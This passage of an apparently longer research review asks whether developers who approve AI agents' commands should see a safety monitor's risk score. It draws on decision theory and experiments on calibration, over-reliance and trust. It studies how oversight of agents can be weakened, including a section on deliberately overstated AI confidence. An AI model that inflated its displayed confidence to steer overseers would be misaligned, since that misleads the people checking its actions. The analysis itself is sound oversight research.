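The score can help only if it adds new information. The other three premises serve to rule out a loss, and each is a claim about human behaviour that only experiments can settle.

### Good's theorem

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free information cannot lower an ideal decision-maker's expected result. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reconstructs the proof and traces its history. Good was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a probability based on more evidence is a better guide to action than one based on less. Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson had published a related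 argument in 1931.

For an overseer, the theorem compares two ways of deciding. Without the score, the overseer must choose one act, a, for every score s that the monitor might have given. With the score, the overseer can choose the best act for each. If EU is expected utility, the average value of an act's possible results, then

Σ P(s) × max EU(a | s) ≥ max Σ P(s) × EU(a | s),

where each sum runs over the possible scores and each maximum over the available acts. The inequality holds because an overseer who sees the score can still choose the act that would have been best without it. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare this to a government that sets the best tax regime for each state separately, which does at least as well as one that must impose a single regime nationwide.

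The two sides are equal if the same decision is best whatever the score. This can happen even with a good monitor. In the earlier example of 100,000 actions, 100 were harmful, and the monitor gave high scores to 80 of these and to 999 harmless ones. The table gives the total loss, measured in needless blocks.

| How the overseer decides | Harm costs 9 | Harm costs 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the score, approving everything | 900 | 9,900 |
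| With the score, reading a high score as 7.4% | 900 | 2,979 |
| With the score, reading a high score as 87% | 1,179 | 2,979 |

When the loss from harm is 9, the probability of harm stays below the 10% cutoff even after a high score, so an ideal overseer approves everything and gains nothing from the score. When the loss is 99, using the score reduces the ideal overseer's total loss by more than two-thirds. The overseer who reads a high score as an 87% probability of harm does just as well when the loss is 99, but does worse than with no score when it is 9.

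The last result doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies to someone who maximises expected utility and updates beliefs by the rules of probability. The source of information doesn't have to be reliable. In Ahmed and Salow's example, a bettor can safely hear a racing tip as long as the bettor has some view of how often the tipster is right. They add that the improvement is only "in expectation", judged by the person's prior beliefs. An overseer who wrongly trusts the 87 will therefore also expect to benefit from seeing it.

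In a footnote, Ahmed and Salow cite John Geanakoplos's work on how the theorem fails for people who process information imperfectly, for example by taking a signal at face value, forgetting things or thinking wishfully.

Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem can fail even for a rational person if their observation is inexact. Their example is an unmarked clock whose hand can point in 60 directions. Someone who glances at it while the hand is at 53 can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three numbers are even, so the glance supports "even" although the hand is at an odd number. Likewise, whenever the hand is at an even number, the glance supports "odd". Someone who will bet on odd or even therefore does better not to look. The example depends on a disputed account of what a glance reveals. It matters little for a printed score of 87, which an overseer can read exactly, but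 a score shown as a shade of red would be more like the clock.

The proof also assumes that the observation doesn't change the value of the acts themselves, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes. A displayed score could break this assumption. A developer who approves a harmful command may face more blame if the log shows a score of 87 beside the approval. The score then makes approving riskier for the developer, who may block actions that the company would want approved.

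### Double counting

An overseer may understand what a score means and still combine it badly with other evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give figures for medical diagnosis that apply equally to monitoring. Suppose one case in 1,000 is harmful, and the human and the AI each flag 70% of harmful cases and 1% of harmless ones. One flag multiplies the odds of harm by 70, which raises the chance of harm to 6.5%. If both flag the case and their errors are independent, the odds are multiplied by 70 again and the chance rises to 83.1%.

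Suppose the developer and the monitor both react to the same thing, such as the word "force" in a command, and always flag the same cases. The second flag adds no information, so the chance is still 6.5%. With a 10% cutoff, the developer should approve, but a developer who treats the monitor's flag as independent confirmation will get 83.1% and block. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect.

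For a common class of loss functions, the benefit of AI advice is the value of its new information minus a penalty for misusing it. The penalty is zero for an ideal decision-maker, which agrees with Good's theorem. For someone who neglects the correlation between the AI's evidence and their own, the result depends on overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The advice always helps if the overlap is below one half, but above that it makes decisions worse unless the AI is capable enough. For example, when the person's own evidence is as precise as their prior knowledge and the overlap is 70%, the advice helps only if the AI's evidence is more than 80% as precise as the person's.

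Those thresholds come from a model in which people estimate a quantity, so they don't carry over exactly to approving and blocking. But the model does suggest that it's risky to display scores from a monitor that reads only the command and the conversation, because its information overlaps heavily with what the developer has already read. A monitor that checks whether anybody still uses a branch can tell the developer something new.

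### Human-aligned calibration

Recalibrating the score doesn't prevent this problem. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) shows that a person may be unable to make the best decisions even with perfectly calibrated confidence values. The paper assumes that a reasonable person acts consistently, meaning that an overseer who blocks a command at one score and one level of personal suspicion would also block it if either were higher.

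The following example has the same structure as one in their proof, with invented numbers. There are 600 actions, and the overseer forms a low, medium or high suspicion of each before seeing the score. Each cell shows how many actions are harmful.

| Overseer's own suspicion | Score 16 | Score 22 | Score 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 of 100 | – | – |
| Medium | 4 of 100 | 40 of 100 | – |
| High | 40 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

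The scores are perfectly calibrated. For instance, of the 200 actions with a score of 22, 44 (22%) are harmful. Overall, the harmful share also rises with the overseer's suspicion, from 4% at low suspicion to 22% at medium and 28% at high. But among actions with a score of 22, those that worry the overseer more are much less likely to be harmful.

Double counting could produce this pattern. The highly suspicious commands with a score of 22 might contain the word "force", which alarms both the developer and the monitor but is usually harmless in this project. A developer who sees the word and treats the command as riskier than its score is counting the word twice. The other commands might have scored 22 for a reason that the developer can't see.

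If harm is 9 times as bad as a needless block, the best policy at a score of 22 is to block actions at medium suspicion and approve them at high suspicion. Following the best policy throughout gives a total loss equal to 288 needless blocks. A consistent overseer who blocks medium-suspicion actions must also block high-suspicion ones, so the lowest loss they can reach is 348. Using suspicion alone gives a loss of 408, so the score still helps a consistent overseer, but less than it could.

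Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose a further requirement, human alignment. It means that the actual chance of harm never falls when the score and the person's own suspicion both stay the same or rise. A consistent person can then make the best possible decisions. If alignment is only approximate, with violations of up to α, the best consistent policy loses at most α × (H + 1.5 × B) per decision, where H is how bad a harm is and B is how bad a needless block is. If violations are at most 2 percentage points and a harm is 9 times as bad as a needless block, the loss per decision is at most 0.21 times as bad as a needless block.

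One way to achieve alignment is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the scores separately for each level of human suspicion. In the example, the software would replace each score with 4 or 40, depending on the cell, and a 10% cutoff would then give the best decision every time. The software would have to ask overseers how suspicious they are before displaying anything. The team would also need enough known outcomes at every level of suspicion, which is harder than getting the data for ordinary recalibration.

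There is moderate evidence that alignment improves decisions. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez examined 15,063 predictions by 471 people, who used an AI's advice to judge paintings, sarcasm, photographs of cities and census records. The AI's confidence was close to aligned only in the city task, which was also the only one where people with advice outperformed the AI alone. But the tasks differ in many other ways, and the researchers urge caution.

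Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) followed this with a card game experiment with 703 participants, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw an AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. In three groups the AI was perfectly calibrated, but the researchers biased which cards players saw, so that the AI's confidence was better aligned with players' impressions in some groups than in others.

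Among players who started with the worse guess, those in the two better-aligned groups switched to the better one more often than those in the least aligned group, by at least 15 percentage points. A fourth group saw cards biased in the same way as the least aligned group's, but with realigned AI figures. Its players made the better final choice only about 2 points more often than the least aligned group. This comparison is the fairer test of changing the display, because the other groups also saw different cards.

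Alignment may also make a score easier to learn to use. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proves that with perfect alignment, the best rule is a cutoff on the score for each level of the person's own confidence. With three levels of suspicion and scores from 0 to 100, an overseer would have to learn three cutoffs. Without alignment, the right choice could differ in each of the 303 combinations of suspicion and score. However, the analysis assumes that people learn the true outcome after every decision, which overseers rarely do for the commands they block.

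### When checking is worth the effort

Before approving or blocking, the developer could look at the list of branches or ask a colleague. If a check would settle the matter, it is worth doing when the time and effort it takes are a smaller loss than the expected loss from the better immediate choice, which is the smaller of p × H and (1 − p) × B.

If harm is 9 times as bad as a needless block and its true probability is 7.4%, a check is worth up to 0.67 of a needless block. A developer who believes the displayed 87% would value the check at only 0.13, because blocking already seems very likely to be right. If the true probability is 30% and the display shows 4%, the check is worth up to 0.70, but the developer would value it at 0.36. If a check is half as burdensome as a needless block, the developer would skip it in both cases and make the wrong decision.

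An accurate score can also reduce checking, and sometimes it should. If the true chance of harm is 0.1%, a check is worth less than one-hundredth as much as avoiding a needless block, and the overseer's time is better spent on another command. The premise that a score must not reduce checking is therefore stricter than necessary. Overseers only need to keep checking the actions where a check is worth the time, but they can't identify those actions from a score they misread.

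## What happens when the displayed confidence is wrong

An overseer who knows how a score is distorted can still decide well by adjusting the cutoff, but someone has to notice the distortion first. Researchers have tested whether people notice, and whether correcting the score changes what they do. None of these experiments involved a monitor watching an agent. In most of them, volunteers answered questions with advice from an AI, and the displayed number was the AI's confidence in its own answer rather than the chance of harm.

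### Noticing a wrong score

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 252 people whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. (The paper is now titled *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy*.) Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its displayed confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. After ten practice photographs, participants judged whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They then worked through 30 more photographs without feedback.

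Half of the participants had no help in judging the AI. Among them, only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised it as underconfident. Both figures are slightly below the one in three expected from picking among the three options at random. Most people thought the displayed confidence was about right. They had little chance of finding out otherwise, because nobody told them which answers were correct, and the difference between 80% confidence and 70% accuracy is only one answer over ten photographs.

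The researchers told the other half at the start whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. These participants also got feedback after each practice photograph and saw the AI's overall accuracy at the end of practice. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI then described it correctly. In the table, over-reliance means switching to a wrong answer from the AI, and under-reliance means failing to switch to a correct one.

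| Average displayed confidence | Told about calibration | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Gain in accuracy from advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | No | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | No | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| 60% | Yes | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | Yes | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | Yes | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |

People who were warned that their AI was overconfident accepted fewer of its wrong answers but also rejected more of its correct ones, so their accuracy hardly improved. People who were told that their AI was underconfident should have relied on it more, but they didn't. Among those with the overconfident AI, average trust in its predictions was 5.2 out of 7 without the warning and 4.4 with it, although its accuracy was the same. The warning was about the AI's confidence scores, but people seem to have taken it to mean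 that the AI itself was less reliable.

The wording of the message about overconfidence may have contributed, because its example was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. A general warning about a monitor's scores might likewise lead developers to dismiss good alarms along with bad ones. Telling them that 30% of past commands with a score of 87 were harmful would give them a number to use in place of the score, but Li and colleagues didn't test that kind of message.

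Recognising a city in a photograph differs from approving a command because each photograph has one correct answer and all mistakes are equally bad. The distortion was also only ten points, whereas a monitor's score can be wrong by fifty or more when harm is rare. An overseer might notice an error that large without help, as long as someone reports how the flagged actions turned out.

### Correcting the score

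A company could correct the confidence score instead of warning people about it. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested this kind of correction on two small neural networks, one trained on Australian weather records and the other on loan records. Correcting the scores with isotonic regression cut the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans.

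In the rain task, 150 people each saw 20 forecasts that displayed only a chance of rain. For each forecast, they imagined planning an outdoor activity and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel. They then learned whether it had rained and rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7. In the loan task, 175 people acted as loan officers. They read about the borrower, rated how likely they were to approve the loan, saw the system's estimate of the chance of repayment, and could revise their rating. They then earned or lost up to 10 cents per decision, depending on whether the borrower had repaid.

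Separate groups of 30 people in the rain task and 35 in the loan task saw five versions of the score:

- the raw score
- the calibrated score
- the calibrated score, further adjusted for how people perceive probabilities
- the raw score with the same adjustment
- a control, with probabilities similar to those in the third version but outcomes chosen at random.

The adjustment comes from prospect theory, an account of risky choices by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. According to the theory, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. The standard formula for the perceived probability is

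w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

Nizri and colleagues set γ to 0.71, which earlier research had estimated for people in the United States. With this value, a displayed 1% feels like about 4%, 10% like 17%, and 90% like 79%. The adjustment approximately reverses the formula so that the perceived probability matches the real one. It displays a 10% chance as about 4.5% and an 80% chance as about 94%.

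The researchers then calculated how strongly each person's ratings correlated with the displayed probabilities. Compared with the raw score, calibration alone raised the correlation slightly for rain and lowered it slightly for loans. The score that was both calibrated and adjusted had the highest correlation in both tasks, and its lead was statistically significant except against the adjusted raw score in the loan task. Adjusting the raw score without calibrating it improved the correlation significantly only for rain.

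Calibration alone unsurprisingly had little effect, since the raw scores were only about 9 points off for rain and 6 for loans, and isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores. People who cancel when the score looks high will cancel on much the same days with either version. The result is therefore weak evidence about a monitor that shows 87 when the true probability is 30%.

A higher correlation also doesn't mean better decisions. Someone who follows a bad score will have a high correlation with it. Someone with a 10% cutoff who always cancels above it and never below it is deciding perfectly, but the correlation will be well short of 1 because the ratings jump from one end of the scale to the other. The adjustment also pushes the displayed numbers towards 0 and 100, and a wider spread can by itself raise the correlation when people's ratings are noisy. The control group had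 similar numbers and a lower correlation, which counts against that explanation, but its members had also watched the predictions fail. The paper reports an average bonus of 31 cents out of a possible $2 for the whole loan task, which isn't enough to tell whether any version of the score led to better lending.

An adjusted score is no longer calibrated, so anyone who takes it literally will misjudge the risk. For example, a developer who applied a 10% cutoff to the adjusted scores would approve commands with up to about a 17% chance of harm.

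The lending task is closer to an overseer's work than the rain task. The loan officers had their own evidence, formed a view before seeing the number, and decided on a request. But the two kinds of mistake cost them the same few cents. In the rain task, people had only the forecast, it rained on about half the days, and cancelling an imaginary outing had no consequences.

### Stated trust and action

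Participants in both of Nizri's tasks reported about the same trust in every version of the score except the random control, even where they followed some versions more closely than others. Li and colleagues similarly found that, without a warning, people adopted the overconfident AI's answer in 70% of cases and the well-calibrated AI's in 57%, but didn't report trusting the overconfident AI more. A company that surveyed its developers about their trust in a monitor could therefore miss that distorted scores were changing what they approved.

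People's stated trust in an AI can still predict whether they accept its advice. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, asked people to rate their trust in an AI after each of 30 decisions and compared each rating with what they did next. Doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times.

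These findings are compatible. Nizri and Li compared groups that saw different scores, while Srinivasan and Thomason followed changes in trust from one decision to the next. A doctor's trust may fall after bad advice and affect the next decision, but that drop doesn't show whether advice with an 80% confidence score is right 80% of the time. The doctors also learned the correct diagnosis every time, which is much more feedback than an overseer usually gets.

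A confidence score may matter less when other information accompanies it. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer. Explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. A written reason such as "this pattern also matches a branch in use" could similarly outweigh a wrong score, because the developer can check it.

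### Overstating confidence on purpose

People who don't use an accurate confidence score well might do better with an inaccurate one. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) made this case in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, using four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and estimating incomes from census records. Participants placed a marker on a scale between two answers, saw where the AI's advice fell on the same scale, and could then move their marker. The advice presented as the AI's was the average response of earlier participants, and it was roughly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.074.

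In the first round, people moved their marker in only about half of the cases. The researchers used these data to train a model of human behaviour, which predicted whether a person would respond to a piece of advice and how far they would move. They then searched for the distortion that would lead the simulated people to the best final answers. If A is the log-odds of the AI's honest confidence in the answer it recommends, the displayed confidence is

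1 / (1 + e^−(αA + β)).

A larger α or β raises the displayed confidence but never changes the recommended answer. If both were 1, for example, an undistorted confidence of 60% would appear as 80%, and 80% would appear as 92%. The best distortion in the simulations overstated the AI's confidence.

The researchers gave half of a new set of participants honest advice and the other half advice with overstated confidence. Accuracy rose with the overstated advice in nearly all of the American groups. In a further test with 100 people in Britain, the overstated advice raised final accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities, or 5.2 points overall. The difference was statistically significant when the researchers combined the results from both countries.

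Overstated confidence helped because the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised. It dated 90% of the paintings correctly, while people without advice managed 64%. If people followed it half the time, regardless of who was right, they would reach 77%. Following it 60% of the time would bring them to nearly 80%. People had been relying on the AI too little, and overstating its confidence led them to follow it more often. The AI outperformed unaided people in all four tasks, and the gains were larger in the two where it was most accurate. If the AI were less accurate than the person, overstating its confidence would lower the person's accuracy.

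Getting developers to follow a monitor more often improves decisions only when the true chance of harm is above the cutoff. Suppose the designers of the earlier example monitor, whose high scores were right 7.4% of the time, exaggerated those scores so that developers blocked more often. Decisions would get worse where harm is 9 times as bad as a needless block and better where it is 99 times as bad, so the designers would need to know the stakes in each project. If they do, they can recommend blocking and keep the score accurate, which also lets a developer who knows more about the stakes disagree.

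Vodrahalli and colleagues don't recommend distorting the displayed confidence in practice, and they acknowledge that it can mislead people. They gave participants no feedback on individual questions and didn't study how people adapt over time. Both omissions make the method look better, because participants had no chance to find out when the AI was confidently wrong.

### After people find out

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, showed participants 60 invented questions, each with an AI's answer and its confidence. For each question, participants bet up to 10 cents on whether the AI was right, and then found out whether it was. In one group, the AI was wrong on questions 11 to 15 while showing 70% to 100% confidence. On all the other questions, its confidence was a good guide to its accuracy.

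Five wrong answers shown with high confidence had a lasting effect. People who saw them bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a control group that didn't, and judged the AI correctly 78% of the time instead of 89%. Afterwards they earned 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 in the control group. Five correct answers shown with low confidence damaged trust less, though earnings still fell to 4.2 cents.

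In a second experiment, the researchers varied the number of confidently wrong answers. One had no statistically significant effect on bets, while nine nearly halved later earnings. After five, people could judge when the AI was right almost as accurately as the control group by the last 20 questions, but they were still reluctant to act on those judgements, betting 5.3 cents instead of 6.8.

Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict the 2022 result, which concerned people who had no time to adapt. The bad answers in Dhuliawala and colleagues' study also came in one burst, whereas a deliberate distortion would be steady, so people could learn to discount it. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, found that people's accuracy in judging an overconfident AI rose from 55% to 87% over 50 trials with feedback. Either way, the benefit of exaggeration is fragile,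 because people who find out will discount the number or rely on the AI less.

Overseers might take a long time to discover that the displayed confidence is exaggerated, because they rarely learn whether a command they blocked was harmless. The exaggeration's influence on their decisions, and any harm it causes, could therefore last for months. It may also affect overseers' confidence in their own judgement. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that people's confidence in their own judgement moves towards the AI's displayed confidence and can stay there after the AI is gone. Immediate feedback weakened the effect.

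### Confident accusations

A high monitor score is like an accusation, and people may treat it differently from confident advice about a painting. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether written accounts of accidents, operations and missed deadlines were true. Each account came with a verdict from a simulated lie detector on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and participants answered on the same scale. The detector was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% of the time for others.

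People's answers were on average 19 points closer to "true" than the detector's verdict when it indicated a lie, but only 5 points further from "true" than its verdict when it indicated the truth. The gap between person and detector grew as the detector became more confident of a lie. Part of that growth probably comes from how the gap is measured, because anyone who avoids the ends of the scale will be further from an extreme verdict than from a mild one. This can't explain why people departed so much more from the detector's verdict when it indicated a lie than when it indicated the truth.

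Resisting the detector's verdicts was a mistake when the detector was good. People who saw the 89% detector reached an AUROC of 0.76, while the detector alone had 0.90. The researchers suggest that people resisted because they assume honesty by default and because accusing someone of lying has negative social consequences. People who rated themselves as good at detecting lies departed further from the verdicts.

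The social discomfort of calling someone a liar may not carry over to overseeing agents, since blocking a command doesn't accuse a person. But overseers may still assume by default that a command is harmless, because most are and developers approve nearly all of them. If so, raising a displayed score from 60 to 90 could produce less extra caution than the experiments with paintings suggest.

### Wrong scores in a real workplace

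The evidence closest to an overseer's job comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that combines administrative records into a risk score from 1 to 20. The score is a rank rather than a probability. It has two component scores, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate if the one for the risk that a child will be removed from home was 18 or higher.

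The county later discovered that a fault had fed the tool wrong data, often zeros in place of real values. Most displayed scores were still correct or close, but some were far off. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores the screeners should have seen and compared the displayed and recalculated scores with the screeners' decisions up to the end of 2017.

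The screeners used the tool. Among cases that should have needed approval to dismiss, the share they sent for investigation rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it. Yet their decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range, so the screeners' extra concern was usually justified.

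Screeners were worse at correcting scores that were too high, and clearly departed from them only at the top of the scale. They sent 66% of the cases that displayed the mandatory label for investigation, and 57% of the cases that displayed it by mistake. In an approval task, the equivalent would be an overseer who catches many dangerous commands with low scores but still blocks many harmless ones with high scores.

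The screeners may not have noticed the fault. They had heard the call and could open the records the tool should have read, so they could reach a sound decision without suspecting the number. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider that access a key reason for the result. The screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed, and the researchers ask whether people hired later would do as well. The researchers were studying past decisions, so they couldn't vary these conditions.

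The hotline resembles agent oversight in that trained people made real decisions with serious consequences, had evidence beside the score and could overrule it. But they regularly found cause for concern, investigating about 45% of cases, whereas a developer may approve hundreds of harmless commands before a dangerous one appears. A developer deciding on the branch-deleting command also starts with less information, and has to check whether a colleague still uses one of the branches.

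## How a score changes the overseer's own checking

The developer can find out whether a colleague still uses a branch by looking at its recent history or messaging the colleague. Seeing a score may affect whether the developer makes that check. A score of 12 might make it seem unnecessary, and a score of 87 might lead the developer to block the command without checking. Researchers have studied this mostly with fact-checkers and doctors, and only recently with people who approve agents' actions.

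### Measuring reliance

Researchers can measure over-reliance and under-reliance only on cases with a known right answer. In one method, people make a judgement, see the AI's advice and then make a final decision. Over-reliance is the share of cases in which a person who was right at first switches to the AI's wrong answer. In the other method, researchers compare a group that sees the AI's output with a group that doesn't. Over-reliance is the number of extra mistakes the first group makes when the AI is wrong. This method also detects over-reliance in people who never formed a judgement of their own.

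The published figures are hard to compare because researchers divide by different totals. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, expert trivia teams switched from a correct answer to an AI's wrong one on only 1.7% of the questions they had right at first. That total includes questions on which the AIs were also right and so couldn't mislead them.

Neither method shows whether following the AI was unreasonable. Suppose a monitor's verdict is right for 95% of commands, while an overseer's own check is right for 90%. An overseer who always follows the monitor makes half as many mistakes as they would alone, yet has the highest possible over-reliance, because they follow the monitor every time it is wrong. Always following the monitor is justified if the overseer has good evidence for the 95%. It also makes the overseer redundant, since automatic blocking would give the same results.

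Deferring to a score is also different from not checking the command at all. Suppose two developers approve the branch-deleting command after seeing a score of 12. One reads the pattern, finds nothing wrong and lets the low score settle a remaining doubt, while the other never reads it. If the command proves harmful, both approvals count as over-reliance, and only a record of what each developer opened and read would distinguish them. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes one discouraging example, an earlier question-answering study in which people opened one or more of the AI's linked sources only 22–28% of the time.

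### Ten displays for fact-checkers

The most detailed evidence on what to display comes from *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025). The researchers asked online workers to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. For each sentence, an AI assistant had already split the text into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and given a verdict. The researchers ran the assistant 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. The assistant's confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict.

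Across all 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time and individual workers 75.1%. The main comparisons use the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower. It was right on only 60.5% of these, and people did better without it. A company would sensibly leave these cases to people.

The experiment had ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without help, one saw two opposing arguments, and the other eight saw different combinations of the search results, the selected quotations, the reasoning, the verdict and the confidence. The confidence appeared as a word with a rounded percentage, such as "low (65%)". The instructions described the percentage as the likelihood that the assistant's rating was correct, and the screen displayed warnings that the assistant's output could be misleading.

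| What people saw | Accuracy | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures. One caption in the paper gives the accuracy without help as 69.3%, but only 67.3% fits the separate results for right and wrong verdicts.

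Search results with quotations were the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. They improved people's answers when the assistant was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped more when the assistant was right, but it also led people to make more mistakes when the assistant was wrong, which cancelled out much of the gain.

A monitor score is most like the display that showed only a verdict and a confidence level, because a score of 87 gives both a verdict of suspected harm and a level of confidence. That display led people to over-rely on the assistant. On sentences that the assistant had wrong, their estimated accuracy was roughly 53%, compared with 61.5% for the unassisted group. The p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if the display had no effect, was .042. This is modest evidence, because the researchers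 compared nine displays with the unassisted group.

The verdict without the confidence level had no statistically significant effect on those sentences, but the estimated effect was also negative and may have been nearly as large. In the fuller displays, over-reliance was statistically significant with and without the confidence level, and the estimated harm was slightly greater without it. The experiment therefore shows a risk in displaying conclusions, but it can't isolate the confidence level's contribution to the over-reliance.

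People spent more time per sentence on average with every form of assistance, and they tended to take longer when the display included a confidence level. Some of the extra time must have gone into reading the assistant's output, so the increase doesn't prove that people checked more. But it does suggest that people can over-rely on assistance even when they spend longer on a case. In a further test, workers who saw the reasoning and verdict still over-relied on them, even though they could double their pay for the session by getting at least 80% of their ratings right.

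### Practised raters and calibrated confidence

The researchers later repeated part of the experiment with the same pool of workers, who by then had more practice. Without help, they were right on 74.1% of the 280 difficult sentences. Search results and quotations no longer improved their accuracy significantly. The full display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered it to 70.0%, which was statistically significant. Accuracy was also lower when the display left out the confidence level, but not significantly. Again, this doesn't establish that the confidence level made the difference.

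The most skilled overseers therefore lost the most from the full display. A company that tested a display on new overseers could find it harmless and keep using it long after it had begun to make experienced overseers worse at checking.

The assistant's confidence levels were fairly well calibrated. When they were low, the assistant was often wrong, so the display gave people an accurate warning. An ideal decision-maker would have used that warning and done at least as well as with no help. Calibration did not prevent the harm, so calibrating a monitor's scores may not be enough to make them safe to display.

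A calibrated score was still useful for choosing which sentences people should check. The researchers accepted the assistant's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and had several unaided people vote on each of the other sentences. Overall accuracy was 89.3%, higher than the assistant's alone. Giving those people search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the gain could be smaller on new ones.

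### Radiologists and AI probabilities

The online workers had little expertise, and their cases were difficult for the AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied 227 professional radiologists on cases across the full range of an AI's confidence. The radiologists examined chest X-rays and estimated the probability of each disease. For some cases, they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history or both. Before starting, they read about the AI's accuracy and looked at 50 example X-rays with its output.

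The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five specialists. Yet showing radiologists its probabilities did not improve their accuracy on average, whereas showing them the clinical history did. Their answers moved towards the AI's probabilities, and their accuracy improved when the AI was very confident but worsened when it was uncertain. They took about as long with the AI as without it, so there is no sign that they saved time by looking less carefully.

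Agarwal and colleagues explain the result with a formula for how people combine evidence. Let q be the probability a person would give without the AI. Let L be how many times more common the AI's output is among positive cases than among negative ones, and let p be the person's final probability. Then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × ln(L) + d × ln(q / (1 − q)),

where b is the weight on the AI's evidence and d the weight on the person's own. Both are 1 for someone who combines independent evidence correctly. If b is smaller than d, the person gives the AI too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect. Automation bias is the reverse.

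The formula that best fitted the radiologists' judgments combined automation neglect, which means giving the AI too little weight, with double counting of what they and the AI had both seen in the X-ray. Suppose an overseer thinks a command has a 20% chance of being harmful, and the monitor gives a score that is four times as common among harmful commands as among harmless ones. If the monitor's evidence is independent of the overseer's, the correct estimate is 50%. An overseer who gives the score half its proper weight will say 33%, which is too low. But if the monitor has reacted to exactly what the overseer has already noticed, the correct estimate is still 20%, and 33% is too high. The same habit therefore makes the overseer rely on the monitor too little for some commands and too much for others.

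Encouraging overseers to trust the monitor more would correct automation neglect but not double counting. Agarwal and colleagues show that people would still benefit from an AI's predictions if automation neglect were their only error, but that double counting can make them worse off. They calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its predictions, and few to a radiologist who does.

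Agarwal and colleagues first circulated the paper in 2023 and used an academic AI model from 2019, so their comparison of its accuracy with radiologists' is dated. Their finding about how people combine evidence depends less on the model. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI gave a recommendation in words instead of a probability. Participants also put too little weight on the AI, even though it was often more accurate than they were.

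### Changes in self-confidence

People's self-confidence tends to move towards the confidence an AI displays, which may also affect whether they think a check is necessary. In a 2025 experiment, Li and colleagues asked 270 people to predict from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone. The AI was right on 80% of its questions and showed an average confidence of 80.4%. The participants were right on about 64% of theirs.

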